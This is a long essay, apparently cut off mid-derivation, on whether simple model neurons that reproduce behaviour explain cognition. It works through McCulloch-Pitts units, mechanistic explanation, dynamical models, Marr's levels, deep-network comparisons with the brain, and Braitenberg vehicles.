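# Can simple neuron models that reproduce behaviour explain cognition?

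## The question, and what a model neuron is

A model neuron, or unit, is a simple equation that represents a nerve cell by turning several weighted inputs into one output. Researchers connect a few units, feed some of them readings from a sensor, use others to drive a motor or pick an option, and compare the result with what an animal or a person does. According to *Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter defending tiny models, one to four units are enough for many of the laboratory tasks used to study decisions. A close match in behaviour can lead people to infer that the animal works the same way as the model.

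Bhatia and Banerjee (2026) give a popular example in *Let's Build a Brain*. They simulate a creature with four neurons and two connections, based on the vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Small changes to the wiring make the creature flee a light or settle beside it. They conclude that behaviour emerges from neural circuits, and they invite readers to imagine what nearly 100 billion neurons can achieve. They also write that biology is far more complex than their creature, and they do not claim that any animal has its wiring. The simulation does not establish that a real light-seeking animal has such a circuit in its head, or that human thought is the same thing on a larger scale, though a reader could easily conclude either.

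The target system is the animal, person or network whose behaviour a modeller wants to explain. A model reproduces that behaviour when it gives the same outputs as the target, to a stated accuracy and over a stated range of inputs. The target's mechanism consists of its parts, what they do and how they fit together to produce the behaviour. The inference in question is that a model that reproduces the target's behaviour also shares its mechanism.

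### From nerve cell to equation

A nerve cell has a body, branches that collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries its own signal away. The cell holds a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals arriving at the synapses, the contact points between cells, push this voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). If the voltage passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that runs down the axon and acts on the next cells. Stronger excitation makes spikes more frequent but rarely bigger.

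The simplest model neuron keeps only the adding-up and the threshold:

$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs, and each weight $w_i$ gives the strength of one connection, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The number $b$ sets how easily the unit responds, and $f$ turns the total into an output. If $f$ is a step function, $y$ is 1 when the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1 and $b=-2$, the unit fires only if both inputs are on. With $b=-1$, it fires if at least one is on. If the second weight is −1 and $b$ is still −1, the unit fires only when the first input is on and the second is off. Modellers who want a graded output replace the step with a smooth curve and read $y$ as a firing rate.

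The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts introduced the all-or-none model neuron in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that a fixed number of active synapses makes it fire, that the only significant delay occurs at the synapse, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, and that the wiring never changes. Tomaso Poggio, a founder of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that McCulloch and Pitts were in a sense describing the first artificial neural network.

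One of McCulloch and Pitts's worked examples is an illusion of touch. If something cold touches the skin briefly and is then removed, you feel heat, but if it stays there longer, you feel only cold. They assumed one receptor for heat and one for cold, counted time in steps of one synaptic delay, and wrote two rules. The neuron for felt heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps ago. The neuron for felt cold fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. A handful of threshold units can carry out both rules and so reproduce the illusion.

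These units have no voltage that builds up and drains away. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds one:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

$V$ is the cell's voltage, $I$ the incoming current and $R$ the resistance of the membrane. The term $-(V - V_{\text{rest}})$ is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value at a speed set by the time constant $\tau$. When $V$ reaches the threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets $V$ to its resting value. With $\tau$ = 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest, a steady input worth 14 millivolts ($R\,I$ = 14) never makes the cell fire, because the leak balances the input just below the threshold. An input worth 20 millivolts produces a spike every 28 milliseconds, or about 36 a second, and raising the input by half, to 30 millivolts, doubles the rate to about 72 a second.

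Both equations leave out most of what a cell contains. *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that single cells compute and store far more information than standard network models allow. McCulloch and Pitts could replace a net that learns with a fictitious net of fixed wiring that gives the same results, but they wrote that neither of them considered this formal equivalence a factual explanation. They thought learning was a lasting change in the real tissue.

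### What the programme claims

The neuroreductionist programme tries to explain behaviour and cognition by the properties and wiring of neurons. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that, for psychology, specifying the net "would contribute all that could be achieved in that field". In 1972 the vision scientist Horace Barlow gave the programme a more biological form in five "dogmas", which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. Barlow held that behaviour depends on the organised pattern of interactions between cells, so the cell is the right level at which to study it. He also held that a percept corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word names. In a stronger wording, a description of how a nerve cell influences and responds to others is complete enough for understanding what the nervous system does. A careful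 version of the doctrine, in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, accepts explanations in terms of cell groups or whole brain regions, but holds that these can be fully broken down into interactions of individual cells. The programme is attractive because it posits no further observer who reads the cells' activity.

The claim that neurons explain cognition has a weak form and a strong one. The weak claim is that brains produce behaviour through the activity of neurons, which hardly any scientist disputes. The strong claim is that facts about neurons suffice to explain cognition. The philosophers Gold and Stoljar called these the trivial and the radical neuron doctrine, and found the radical one unsupported; a reply, *Neuron doctrine* (1999), called the division artificial. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, writes that psychological explanations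 remain independent under the trivial doctrine, even though neurons implement them, whereas under the radical doctrine the explanation lies in neuronal properties. A four-unit creature that finds a lamp illustrates the weak claim. It gives the strong claim much less support, because it shows only that units of this sort can produce such behaviour, not how any animal does it.

### Why a match is not a proof

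A model can correctly predict a behaviour and still be wrong about what produces it, though it is tempting to treat the successful prediction as proof. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examined how researchers argue from network models to brains. They found that these arguments relied on a premise few would defend openly: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.

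Guest and Martin argue that nobody really believes the premise, and their evidence is how researchers respond when a network fails. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition network will label it a gibbon. The network is not doing what humans do, so by the premise it cannot have correlated with human data in the first place. Researchers never draw that conclusion. They say the network needs different training or an extra component, and carry on.

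If a model works as people do, its output should match theirs, but a match does not prove that the model works as people do. Inferring that it does is called affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because something else may have produced the match. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and keep the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. Someone who knew this would not study the chip to learn how the cogs work, or conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

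The clocks are an example of multiple realisability, which means that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. This can lead to underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible mechanisms equally well. New evidence can resolve underdetermination without changing multiple realisability. For example, opening the clocks would show which mechanism each one uses, but it would still be true that both mechanisms can tell the time.

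McCulloch and Pitts had recognised all this in 1943. They proved that, for any behaviour their logic can express, indefinitely many differently wired nets produce it. They also proved that whether an inhibitory synapse vetoes firing outright or only raises the threshold makes no difference to what nets can do, apart from timing, as long as the nets can be rewired to suit. They noted that other assumptions about the skin receptors, with other nets, would also have produced the heat illusion. They concluded that "inference from any sample of overt behavior to nervous nets is not unique", although only one net in fact exists. So while they promised that the net would give psychology everything, they also explained why psychologists could not identify it from behaviour.

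How far Guest and Martin's charge applies to working scientists is less certain. They recast ordinary sentences from published papers as deductions, and they acknowledge that authors who write "may" are making a weaker, probabilistic claim. They also note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. Science can hardly do without such inference. The deductive version of the argument therefore fails, but we can still ask how strongly a match with behaviour supports a model.

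### What a match is worth

Probability theory gives an exact answer for any two models, $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid B)}{P(M_2 \mid B)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(B \mid M_1)}{P(B \mid M_2)}$$

The left side is the odds between the two models after observing B. The first fraction on the right is the odds before observing B, and the second is the probability of B under one model divided by its probability under the other. When both models reproduce B equally well, the second fraction is 1, so the odds don't change even if the observation is repeated a hundred times. B still counts against any model that makes it improbable.

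The heat illusion can serve as a hypothetical example. Suppose there are three possible explanations. On the "central net" account, neurons behind the skin compute felt heat from the cold receptor's signals, as McCulloch and Pitts proposed. On the "receptor rebound" account, the heat receptor itself fires as the chilled skin warms up again. On the "separate lines" account, each receptor produces only its own sensation and does not respond to rewarming. Suppose observers first find that people feel warmth after a brief cold touch, then block the heat receptor, repeat the touch, and find that people still feel warmth.

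| Account | Probability at the start | Chance of warmth after a cold touch | Probability once seen | Chance of warmth with heat receptor blocked | Probability once seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central net | 25% | 0.9 | 33% | 0.9 | 82% |
| Receptor rebound | 50% | 0.9 | 65% | 0.1 | 18% |
| Separate lines | 25% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.05 | under 1% |

After the first observation, a supporter of the central net can truthfully say that the evidence has raised its probability from 25 to 33 per cent. It rose only because the separate lines became much less probable. The odds of the central net against the receptor rebound are still one to two. The second observation is nine times as probable under the central net as under the rebound, which changes those odds to four and a half to one in favour of the central net.

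The percentages are divided among only the three listed accounts, so they will add up to a hundred even if the true mechanism is a fourth that nobody has thought of. Guest and Martin similarly argue that inference to the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from. They suspect that the study of brains with network models may not have reached that stage.

### Old behaviour, new behaviour, interventions

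The value of $P(B \mid M)$ also depends on how the modeller arrived at the model. McCulloch and Pitts had a recipe for building a net that produces any stated behaviour, provided that the behaviour does not depend on the indefinitely distant past and does not require firing when every input has been silent. Their net for the heat illusion was therefore certain to produce the illusion. They could have built a net for the opposite illusion just as easily, so the fit is no evidence that nerves are wired that way. In a 1988 passage that Guest and Martin quote, the psychologist Massaro made the same complaint about later networks, saying that a single model could simulate results that imply mutually exclusive mental processes. If a model is flexible enough to fit any result, its fit to the observed result is little evidence for it. Modellers guard against this by testing the model on observations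 they held back while adjusting it. Success on such held-out data shows that the model has captured a regularity in the behaviour, but a rival model with a quite different internal structure may have captured the same regularity.

Predicting behaviour that nobody has yet looked for is a harder test. The heat-illusion net makes one such prediction, which McCulloch and Pitts did not discuss. When a *long* cold touch ends, the cold receptor has just fired and then gone silent, so the neuron for felt heat fires, and people should feel a flash of warmth. If they did, that would be further evidence against separate lines for heat and cold. But receptor rebound would also explain the warmth, since skin warms up after a long chill as well as after a short one. Even a successful new prediction can therefore fail to distinguish between two mechanisms.

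Correct predictions about neural activity are better evidence for a model than matching behaviour. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a circuit model that researchers built from known physiology, without training it on data from animal experiments. It learned to sort patterns of dots about as well as laboratory animals, with much the same erratic progress. It also led the team to counterintuitive activity in a group of neurons that people working with the animals had not noticed in their data. Many different circuits could produce the matching learning curve, but there would be no particular reason to expect a model that had only the behaviour right to predict the unnoticed activity.

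An intervention changes one part of a system to see what else changes, and in the table it distinguished mechanisms that observation alone had not. Two mechanisms that produce the same ordinary behaviour will often behave differently when a particular part is removed. Predicting that difference requires a model of the whole circuit, because the obvious reading of a result can be wrong. Parker describes a small circuit in which one cell inhibits two others, and the second of those also inhibits the first. Removing the inhibiting cell makes both of the others more active, but the second then inhibits the first more strongly, which may cancel the first one's gain. An experimenter who records only from the first cell would then see no change, and may wrongly conclude that the removed cell had no influence on it.

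## What counts as a mechanistic explanation

An intervention can distinguish two mechanisms only if it is clear which part of each model represents which part of the animal. For about 25 years, philosophers of biology have worked on what this correspondence involves and how much of it a model needs in order to explain anything.

### Parts and what they do

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Many later writers start from this definition. One of the paper's examples is the synapse, where a neuron releases transmitter molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and so change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. These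 must be organised so that the cells lie close enough for diffusion to work and the steps happen in the right order and at the right rate.

Machamer and colleagues insisted that explanations include activities because a list of parts leaves out whatever produces the change. They point out that pneumonia is cured by what penicillin does, not by the penicillin itself. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow whose activity nobody can specify is a gap in the explanation. A connectome, which is a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, has many such arrows. It shows that one cell contacts another, but often not what the contact does.

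Neuroscientists have explained some real circuits this way. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the biologist Bence Ölveczky recalls tracing signals through the retina, and through the brain areas zebra finches use to sing, until a complex computation turned into a sequence of simple ones. The cortex has been much harder to explain this way, and Ölveczky suggests that neuroscientists may need a different idea of what it means to understand it.

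### Which parts belong

Many cells in a rat's brain play no role in navigating a maze, so mechanists need a test for which parts belong to the mechanism. Carl Craver proposed one, mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and getting the animal to perform the behaviour changes what the part does. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, meets both conditions. Damage to it makes rats lose their way, and when a healthy rat runs a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire at particular places. Stopping the heart also stops navigation, but because it stops all other behaviour too, Craver counts the heart as a background condition.

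The philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter found a flaw in the second half of the test. An ideal intervention changes one thing and affects others only through it. But a rat's navigating consists of what its parts are doing, so nobody can start the navigating first and then let it act on the hippocampus. Craver, with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, later redefined the parts of a mechanism as those that lie causally between the input that starts a behaviour and the behaviour itself. Experimenters still disturb the cell and watch the rat, then give the rat a maze and record from the cell.

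### From parts to variables

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned these ideas into a requirement for mathematical models, which they called the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M. Under 3M, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A model that doesn't meet this requirement may still predict well, but it only redescribes the phenomenon.

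The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron partly meets the standard for a mechanistic explanation. Its voltage $V$ and resistance $R$ correspond to quantities that an electrode can measure in a real cell. But the rule that resets $V$ after a spike replaces the whole sequence of ion flows that produces and ends a real spike, rather than representing any single event in the cell.

A model can fall short of a full explanation because it lacks evidence or because it lacks detail. A how-possibly model shows one way a system could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually model has parts and interactions that have been shown to correspond to the target's. A sketch lacks detail, leaving gaps or using placeholder words where a fuller account would name parts. A model can be complete in every detail and still be how-possibly, as many computer simulations are. *Ecological Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*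 also requires each part to be a real component with a location and a size, not just the name of a function.

The history of the nerve spike shows a model moving from one status to the other. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in the giant axon of the squid. They wrote the membrane's conductance to potassium as

$$g_K = \bar{g}_K\, n^4$$

where $\bar{g}_K$ is the maximum and $n$ varies between 0 and 1 with the voltage. They suggested a physical picture to go with it. Potassium crosses the membrane only where four charged particles have all moved into position, and each is in position with probability $n$. At $n = 0.5$ the conductance is a sixteenth of its maximum, and at $n = 0.9$ about two thirds. Nobody had seen such particles, and Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for the picture.

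Craver argued in 2006 that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were not yet a full mechanistic explanation, because terms such as "activation" were filler. Arnon Levy replied that the model deliberately describes the summed behaviour of many small things, as much good biology does. Cao and Yamins (2021) report in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that both sides agree the model is mechanistic once its variables stand for subunits of the ion channels. Biologists later found that a potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor. The equations had not changed since 1952, but people now knew what they stood for. Hodgkin and Huxley had also noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the data better, so a modeller who cared only about fit could have chosen a power that didn't match the number of subunits.

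### The switching fingers

Kaplan and Craver tested their requirement on the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which has no neurons in it. The blog post *Coordination and Haken Kelso Bunz Model* (2010) describes the behaviour being modelled, in which people hold out both index fingers and wag them from side to side. Most people can easily do this either in phase, with both fingers moving towards the midline together, or alternating, with one moving in while the other moves out. Other patterns are highly unstable. People who start out alternating and steadily speed up become more erratic, and at around three or four cycles a second they slip into the in-phase pattern without meaning to. People who start in phase never slip into alternating.

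Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published their model in 1985. Let $x$ be the phase difference between the fingers, so that $x = 0$ is in phase and $x = \pi$ is alternating. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -a \sin x - 2b \sin 2x$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. Both sines are zero at $x = 0$ and at $x = \pi$, so either pattern persists if nothing disturbs it. To see what happens after a small disturbance, put $x = \pi + \varepsilon$. Since $\sin(\pi + \varepsilon) \approx -\varepsilon$ and $\sin(2\pi + 2\varepsilon) \approx 2\varepsilon$,

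$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} \approx (a - 4b)\,\varepsilon$$

The disturbance dies away only if $a - 4b$ is negative, that is, if $b/a$ exceeds 1/4. The same steps at $x = 0$ give a rate of $-(a + 4b)$, which is always negative, so the in-phase pattern is always stable. If $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up, the alternating pattern must become unstable at some speed. Slowing down again does not restore the alternating pattern, because the fingers have already switched to the in-phase pattern, which is stable at every speed.

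The table gives the rates for $a = 1$. The last column comes from a third resting point, at $\cos x = -a/4b$, which separates starting positions that return to alternating from those that end up in phase.

| $b/a$ | Rate at alternating | Rate at in phase | Largest push from which alternating recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −5 | 76° |
| 0.5 | −1 | −3 | 60° |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | 34° |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2 | none |
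| 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.8 | none |

The model needs an explanation of why $b/a$ falls with speed, and its creators had one. *Movement Coordination* (2009) notes that the equation follows from a pair of coupled oscillators, one for each finger. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the positions of the fingers, the push on the first finger is $(\dot y_1 - \dot y_2)\,[\alpha + \beta (y_1 - y_2)^2]$, with $\alpha$ negative and $\beta$ positive, and the push on the second is equal and opposite. Averaging over a cycle in which both fingers swing with amplitude $A$ gives $a = |\alpha| - \beta A^2/2$ and $b = \beta A^2/8$, so the condition $b/a > 1/4$ becomes $\beta A^2 > |\alpha|$. People make smaller movements as they go faster, so $A$ shrinks until the condition fails.

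Kelso had already observed the switch, and the three built the equation to produce it, so reproducing the switch did not test the equation. But the equation also had consequences that they had not built in. As $b/a$ drops from 1 to 0.3, the alternating pattern should take fifteen times as long to recover from a nudge, and if the random jitter acting on the fingers stays constant, the variance of $x$ should also grow fifteenfold. Kelso and colleagues looked for both effects in 1986 and 1987 and found that fluctuations grew and recovery slowed as the switch approached.

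The model predicts new behaviour, but Kaplan and Craver would still class it as a description. The variable $x$ is a relation between two fingers, and neither $a$ nor $b$ stands for a property of a nerve or a muscle. The equation predicts what follows a nudge to a finger, but not what follows a cut nerve or damage to a patch of cortex, because nothing in it represents them. Researchers have also extended it to an arm and a leg, to a limb and a metronome, and to two people watching each other. Two people share no nerves, so their movements must be coupled through sight. If the same equation fits both them and a single pair of hands, then a good fit can't show how the hands are coupled.

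That seems right about the hands, but "only describes" understates what the model does. Given a coupling of this form, the equation explains why the change is abrupt, why it goes one way and why signs of trouble appear beforehand. It doesn't explain why the coupling has that form or what in the body produces it. Kelso evidently wanted to know that too, since Jirsa, Kelso and Fuchs (1999) tried to connect behaviour in a two-handed coordination experiment with a theory of brain activity.

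### Explaining without a map

In a 2008 paper, Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein defended explanations like the finger equation as they stand. On their view, a dynamical explanation works like a law of nature, in that the behaviour follows from the starting conditions. It also supports claims about what would have happened at another speed or after a harder push. Their better argument concerns systems whose parts constantly influence one another. Taking such a system apart to explain its behaviour destroys that behaviour.

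Mechanists answer the first point with an old counterexample, which shows that deriving a fact isn't enough to explain it. Anyone can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. The second point is harder to dismiss. Feedback makes parts difficult to study separately, but the parts are still real, so how much the point proves depends on the system. The mathematical form of a model also doesn't determine whether it is mechanistic. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, challenged the assumption that dynamical explanations all appeal to laws, and argued that some of them describe mechanisms. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is also a differential equation, and its variable describes a property of one part of the system.

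Physicists can simulate a flowing fluid with particles that hop between points on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another. Real fluids don't have this structure, but on a large scale the simulated flow follows the same equations as water. In 2014, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued that such a minimal model explains because physicists can show that the omitted details make no difference, not because it resembles the fluid. The philosopher Marc Lange replied that this demonstration works only because the grid and the fluid do have something in common, such as the conservation of momentum.

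Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, brought this kind of argument to nerve cells. Some neurons can fire at any rate, however slow, once the current passes a threshold. They achieve this with very different sets of ion channels. The mathematicians Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that detailed models of such cells all reduce, close to the threshold, to a single equation:

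$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (1 - \cos\theta) + (1 + \cos\theta)\,I$$

Here $\theta$ marks the cell's position in its firing cycle and $I$ is the suitably scaled current above threshold. The firing rate grows as the square root of $I$, so quadrupling $I$ doubles the rate. The equation cannot satisfy 3M because it contains no ion channels, and the derivation shows why it needs none. A mechanist can correctly reply that Ermentrout and Kopell started from models of cells with channels, but studying one cell's channels, however thoroughly, would not show why all these cells behave alike.

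Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, drew on calculations that neuroscientists find in many brain areas and species. One is normalisation, in which a cell's response is its own drive divided by the pooled drive of its neighbours and itself. In the simplest form

$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_k D_k}$$

With $\gamma = 100$ spikes a second and $\sigma = 10$, a cell with a drive of 10 fires 50 times a second on its own. If its neighbours add a combined drive of 30, it fires only 20 times a second. The visual cortex and the fruit fly's sense of smell both show this pattern, probably through different circuitry. Chirimuuta argues that the calculation's usefulness explains the pattern. Neighbouring cells carry overlapping information, and dividing by the pool removes some of the repetition. A mechanist can accept this as an explanation of why a brain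 would do the calculation and still ask how the fly's brain does it.

Chirimuuta's later book, *The Brain Abstracted*, goes further by questioning what the models are mapped onto. According to its review in BJPS Review of Books, the book holds that neuroscientists study reduced preparations and not the full brain, so in an important sense they construct the systems their theories apply to. This is a useful warning about any claimed mapping, because a model that matches a slice of tissue in a dish may not match a moving animal. It is no reason to treat all mappings as equal, since experimenters who choose a preparation still can't choose how it responds when they block a receptor.

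Psychologists explain a good deal without mentioning neurons. A typical model of how people sort objects into categories stores past examples and compares each new object with them, giving more weight to the features the person is attending to. Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2011 that such functional models are complete explanations. Experimenters can manipulate the models' variables, for instance by drawing attention to colour, and the sorting changes as predicted, even if "attention weight" corresponds to no single place in the brain. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued the same year that functional models are mechanism sketches, which neuroscientists must complete by identifying the parts that perform each function. Weiskopf objects that several functions may share the same tissue, in which case nobody will find a separate part for each one.

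Both mantelpiece clocks contain something that beats at a regular rate and something that counts the beats. This correctly explains how each keeps time, but we can't tell from it which one needs winding. So Kaplan and Craver probably claim too much when they rule out every explanation that doesn't map onto a mechanism. But dynamical, minimal and functional models are general because they hold across different mechanisms, so fitting one to an animal does not identify the mechanism inside it.

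### Marr's three levels

Many neuroscientists sort these disputes with a scheme from David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that understanding an information-processing device requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

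Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices because addition fits the rules of shopping. The order of the goods doesn't change the bill, and buying nothing costs nothing. The register may represent numbers in decimal or binary digits and add them from the right, carrying as it goes. Either gears or transistors can perform these steps.

A match in behaviour is evidence mainly about Marr's computational level. Richer behavioural data can also provide evidence about the algorithm. For example, a cash register that adds digit by digit should take longer over long numbers, while one that looks up stored answers need not. Behaviour doesn't reveal the implementation unless the speed or faults of the physical parts affect it. Marr's three levels are three descriptions of the whole cash register, whereas in Craver's account a lower level contains the parts of the thing above.

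### Can a trained network explain?

Engineers build image-recognition networks from layers of simple units and adjust the connections until the network correctly names the objects in photographs. They don't design the steps between photograph and name. The most contested use of the mapping requirement is now in deciding whether such networks explain vision. Cao and Yamins argue that some do, once the requirement properly accounts for abstraction. They add two conditions to it and call the revised version 3M++.

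First, a model must run, meaning that it can do the task on new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram of boxes labelled with brain areas fails this requirement because it can't take an input, such as a picture, and produce a response. This requirement also guards against leaving out too much, since a model that lacks an essential feature will not be able to do the task.

The second condition concerns what counts as a match. No two monkeys have brains that correspond neuron for neuron. In the higher visual areas, researchers therefore predict the response of a neuron in one monkey by a weighted sum of the responses of many neurons in the same area of another. Cao and Yamins allow a model the same latitude and no more:

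$$n_i^{\text{monkey}}(x) \approx \sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j^{\text{model}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, and the weights $a_{ji}$ must stay the same for every image. The rule excludes some very accurate models. Cao and Yamins discuss a seven-layer network that was trained to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical cell and predicted held-out responses well. The network reproduces the cell's behaviour without explaining it, because the cell does not have seven subsystems in a row and nothing in it corresponds to the network's weights.

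Object-recognition networks do better. Their early layers best predict early visual areas, and their late layers best predict the inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition. Published networks have accounted for about half the variance in the responses of neurons in that area. One monkey's responses don't perfectly predict another's either, and after adjusting for this, Cao and Yamins put the figure at about 87 per cent. (They give correlations of 0.7 for the model and 0.8 between animals. Dividing the first by the second and squaring the result would give 77 per cent.) They acknowledge that the unexplained part is substantial. They also compared the networks with an imaginary ideal observer that knows the category of every object. It solves the task perfectly but predicts the neurons less well than the networks do, so the match does not come from getting the answer right.

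A newer experiment tests whether networks meet the second condition. Cao and Yamins hold that the matching should work in both directions, as it does between animals. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested the neglected direction by using neurons to predict the units of networks. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), they recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques viewing 1,320 images. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' features. Prediction worked both ways between the two monkeys, so the method is less likely to be at fault. Enlarging a network made it better at predicting neurons but made its units harder to predict from them. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the features that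 did align with the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. By Cao and Yamins's standard, then, only parts of these networks map onto the brain.

Cao and Yamins propose a contravariance principle in a companion paper to explain why a network that was never trained on brain data would come to resemble a brain. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that can both do it are more likely to be alike. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea and treats the layer-by-layer correspondence as evidence that the match isn't due only to the flexibility of a model with many features. If the principle holds, a very small model's success on an easy task is weak evidence that a brain works the same way. Steering towards a lamp is easy, so there should be many ways to do it, and finding a four-neuron circuit that succeeds rules out very few of them. Muzellec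 and Kar's results suggest that even object recognition leaves some room for different solutions.

A model that matches the brain may still not help us understand it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* warns that a model may make predictions without providing a compressed description, so scientists who could not understand the brain end up with a model they cannot understand either. Cao and Yamins think such a description may not exist, because selection, whether by evolution or by training, need not produce anything like Marr's algorithmic level, with short steps and variables that make psychological sense. They think researchers can understand such a system through the pressures that shaped it, by asking what task and constraints would lead to its responses.

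Adrien Doerig and colleagues defended a looser position in *The Neuroconnectionist Research Programme* (2023). They treat networks as a language for stating theories about the brain, and judge the programme as a whole by whether it keeps producing new predictions that succeed, so no single failure refutes it. This fairly describes how the field works, including its habit of repairing a network after each failure, but a productive programme can contain any number of models with the wrong mechanism. Konrad Kording, a computational neuroscientist, advises a different attitude in the title of an October 2026 essay, *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*. A quietist in philosophy declines to offer a theory on a disputed question. Neuroscientists lose little by declining to define explanation. But if they claim that an animal works as their model does, experiments can test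 that claim, whether or not they call it an explanation.

### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow range from toy vehicles to language models, and the same four questions apply to each.

1. **What did the model match?** It may be an average score, the pattern of individual errors, the response to a new situation or the activity of neurons. The behaviour itself needs checking too. Craver, whom *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes, warned that explanations fail when the phenomenon is fictitious, or when someone has described it wrongly or only in part.

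2. **Do the parts map?** For every variable and connection in the model, someone should be able to name what it stands for in the target, and to give evidence that does not come from the model's own success.

3. **Do interventions agree?** Removing or driving a part of the model should have the same effect as doing the same to the corresponding part of the target, a condition that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes mathematically exact.

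4. **At what level of detail do the modellers make their claim?** The philosopher John Bickle would take explanations of mind down to molecules, while the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues want a careful analysis of behaviour first. A claim about firing rates can be true when the same claim about ion channels would be false.

Cao and Yamins illustrate the fourth question with a computer chip. Engineers describe the chip as logic gates that handle only ones and zeros, although its voltages vary continuously. This description is accurate as long as the chip runs below a certain speed. Above that speed, the voltages don't settle in time and the logic diagram no longer predicts what the chip will do, even though its components are the same.

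## Steering with a few neurons: light-seeking vehicles and a robot cricket

It is easiest to see how much behaviour reveals about a mechanism when the mechanism is already known. Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) describes thought experiments with small machines that have sensors at the front, motors at the back and, in the early chapters, only a few wires in between. Braitenberg did not build them, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in a review that anyone could, and that people had built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. The best known were the "tortoises" of the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, wheeled robots from the late 1940s. Each had a light sensor, a touch switch and two vacuum-tube circuits that stood in for two neurons. A tortoise would approach a moderate light, turn away from a very bright one and find its way around furniture.

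### Two eyes and two motors

Bhatia and Banerjee call their version of the vehicles "sparks". Their first spark has one eye and one flipper, which beats faster in brighter light. It can't steer, so it usually misses the light unless it happens to be facing it. They then give it an eye and a flipper on each side, with each eye exciting the flipper on its own side. A light on the left makes the left flipper beat faster, which turns the spark to the right, away from the light. If the wires cross, the spark turns towards the light instead, but it speeds up all the way and overshoots. For the last version, they uncross the wires and make them inhibitory, so the flipper nearer the light slows down. This spark turns towards the light and comes to rest beside it. Bhatia and Banerjee write that someone who didn't know the wiring might think the first two-eyed spark fears the light, the second attacks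 it and the third loves it.

A little algebra shows how much of this an observer could work out from outside. Let $s_L$ and $s_R$ be the readings of the left and right sensors, $v_0$ the speed of each motor in the dark, and $w$ the strength of each wire. An excitatory wire adds $w$ times the reading to a motor's speed, and an inhibitory wire subtracts it. The vehicle turns left when the right motor runs faster, at a rate proportional to $v_R - v_L$. With crossed excitation,

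$$v_R - v_L = (v_0 + w s_L) - (v_0 + w s_R) = w(s_L - s_R)$$

and with uncrossed inhibition,
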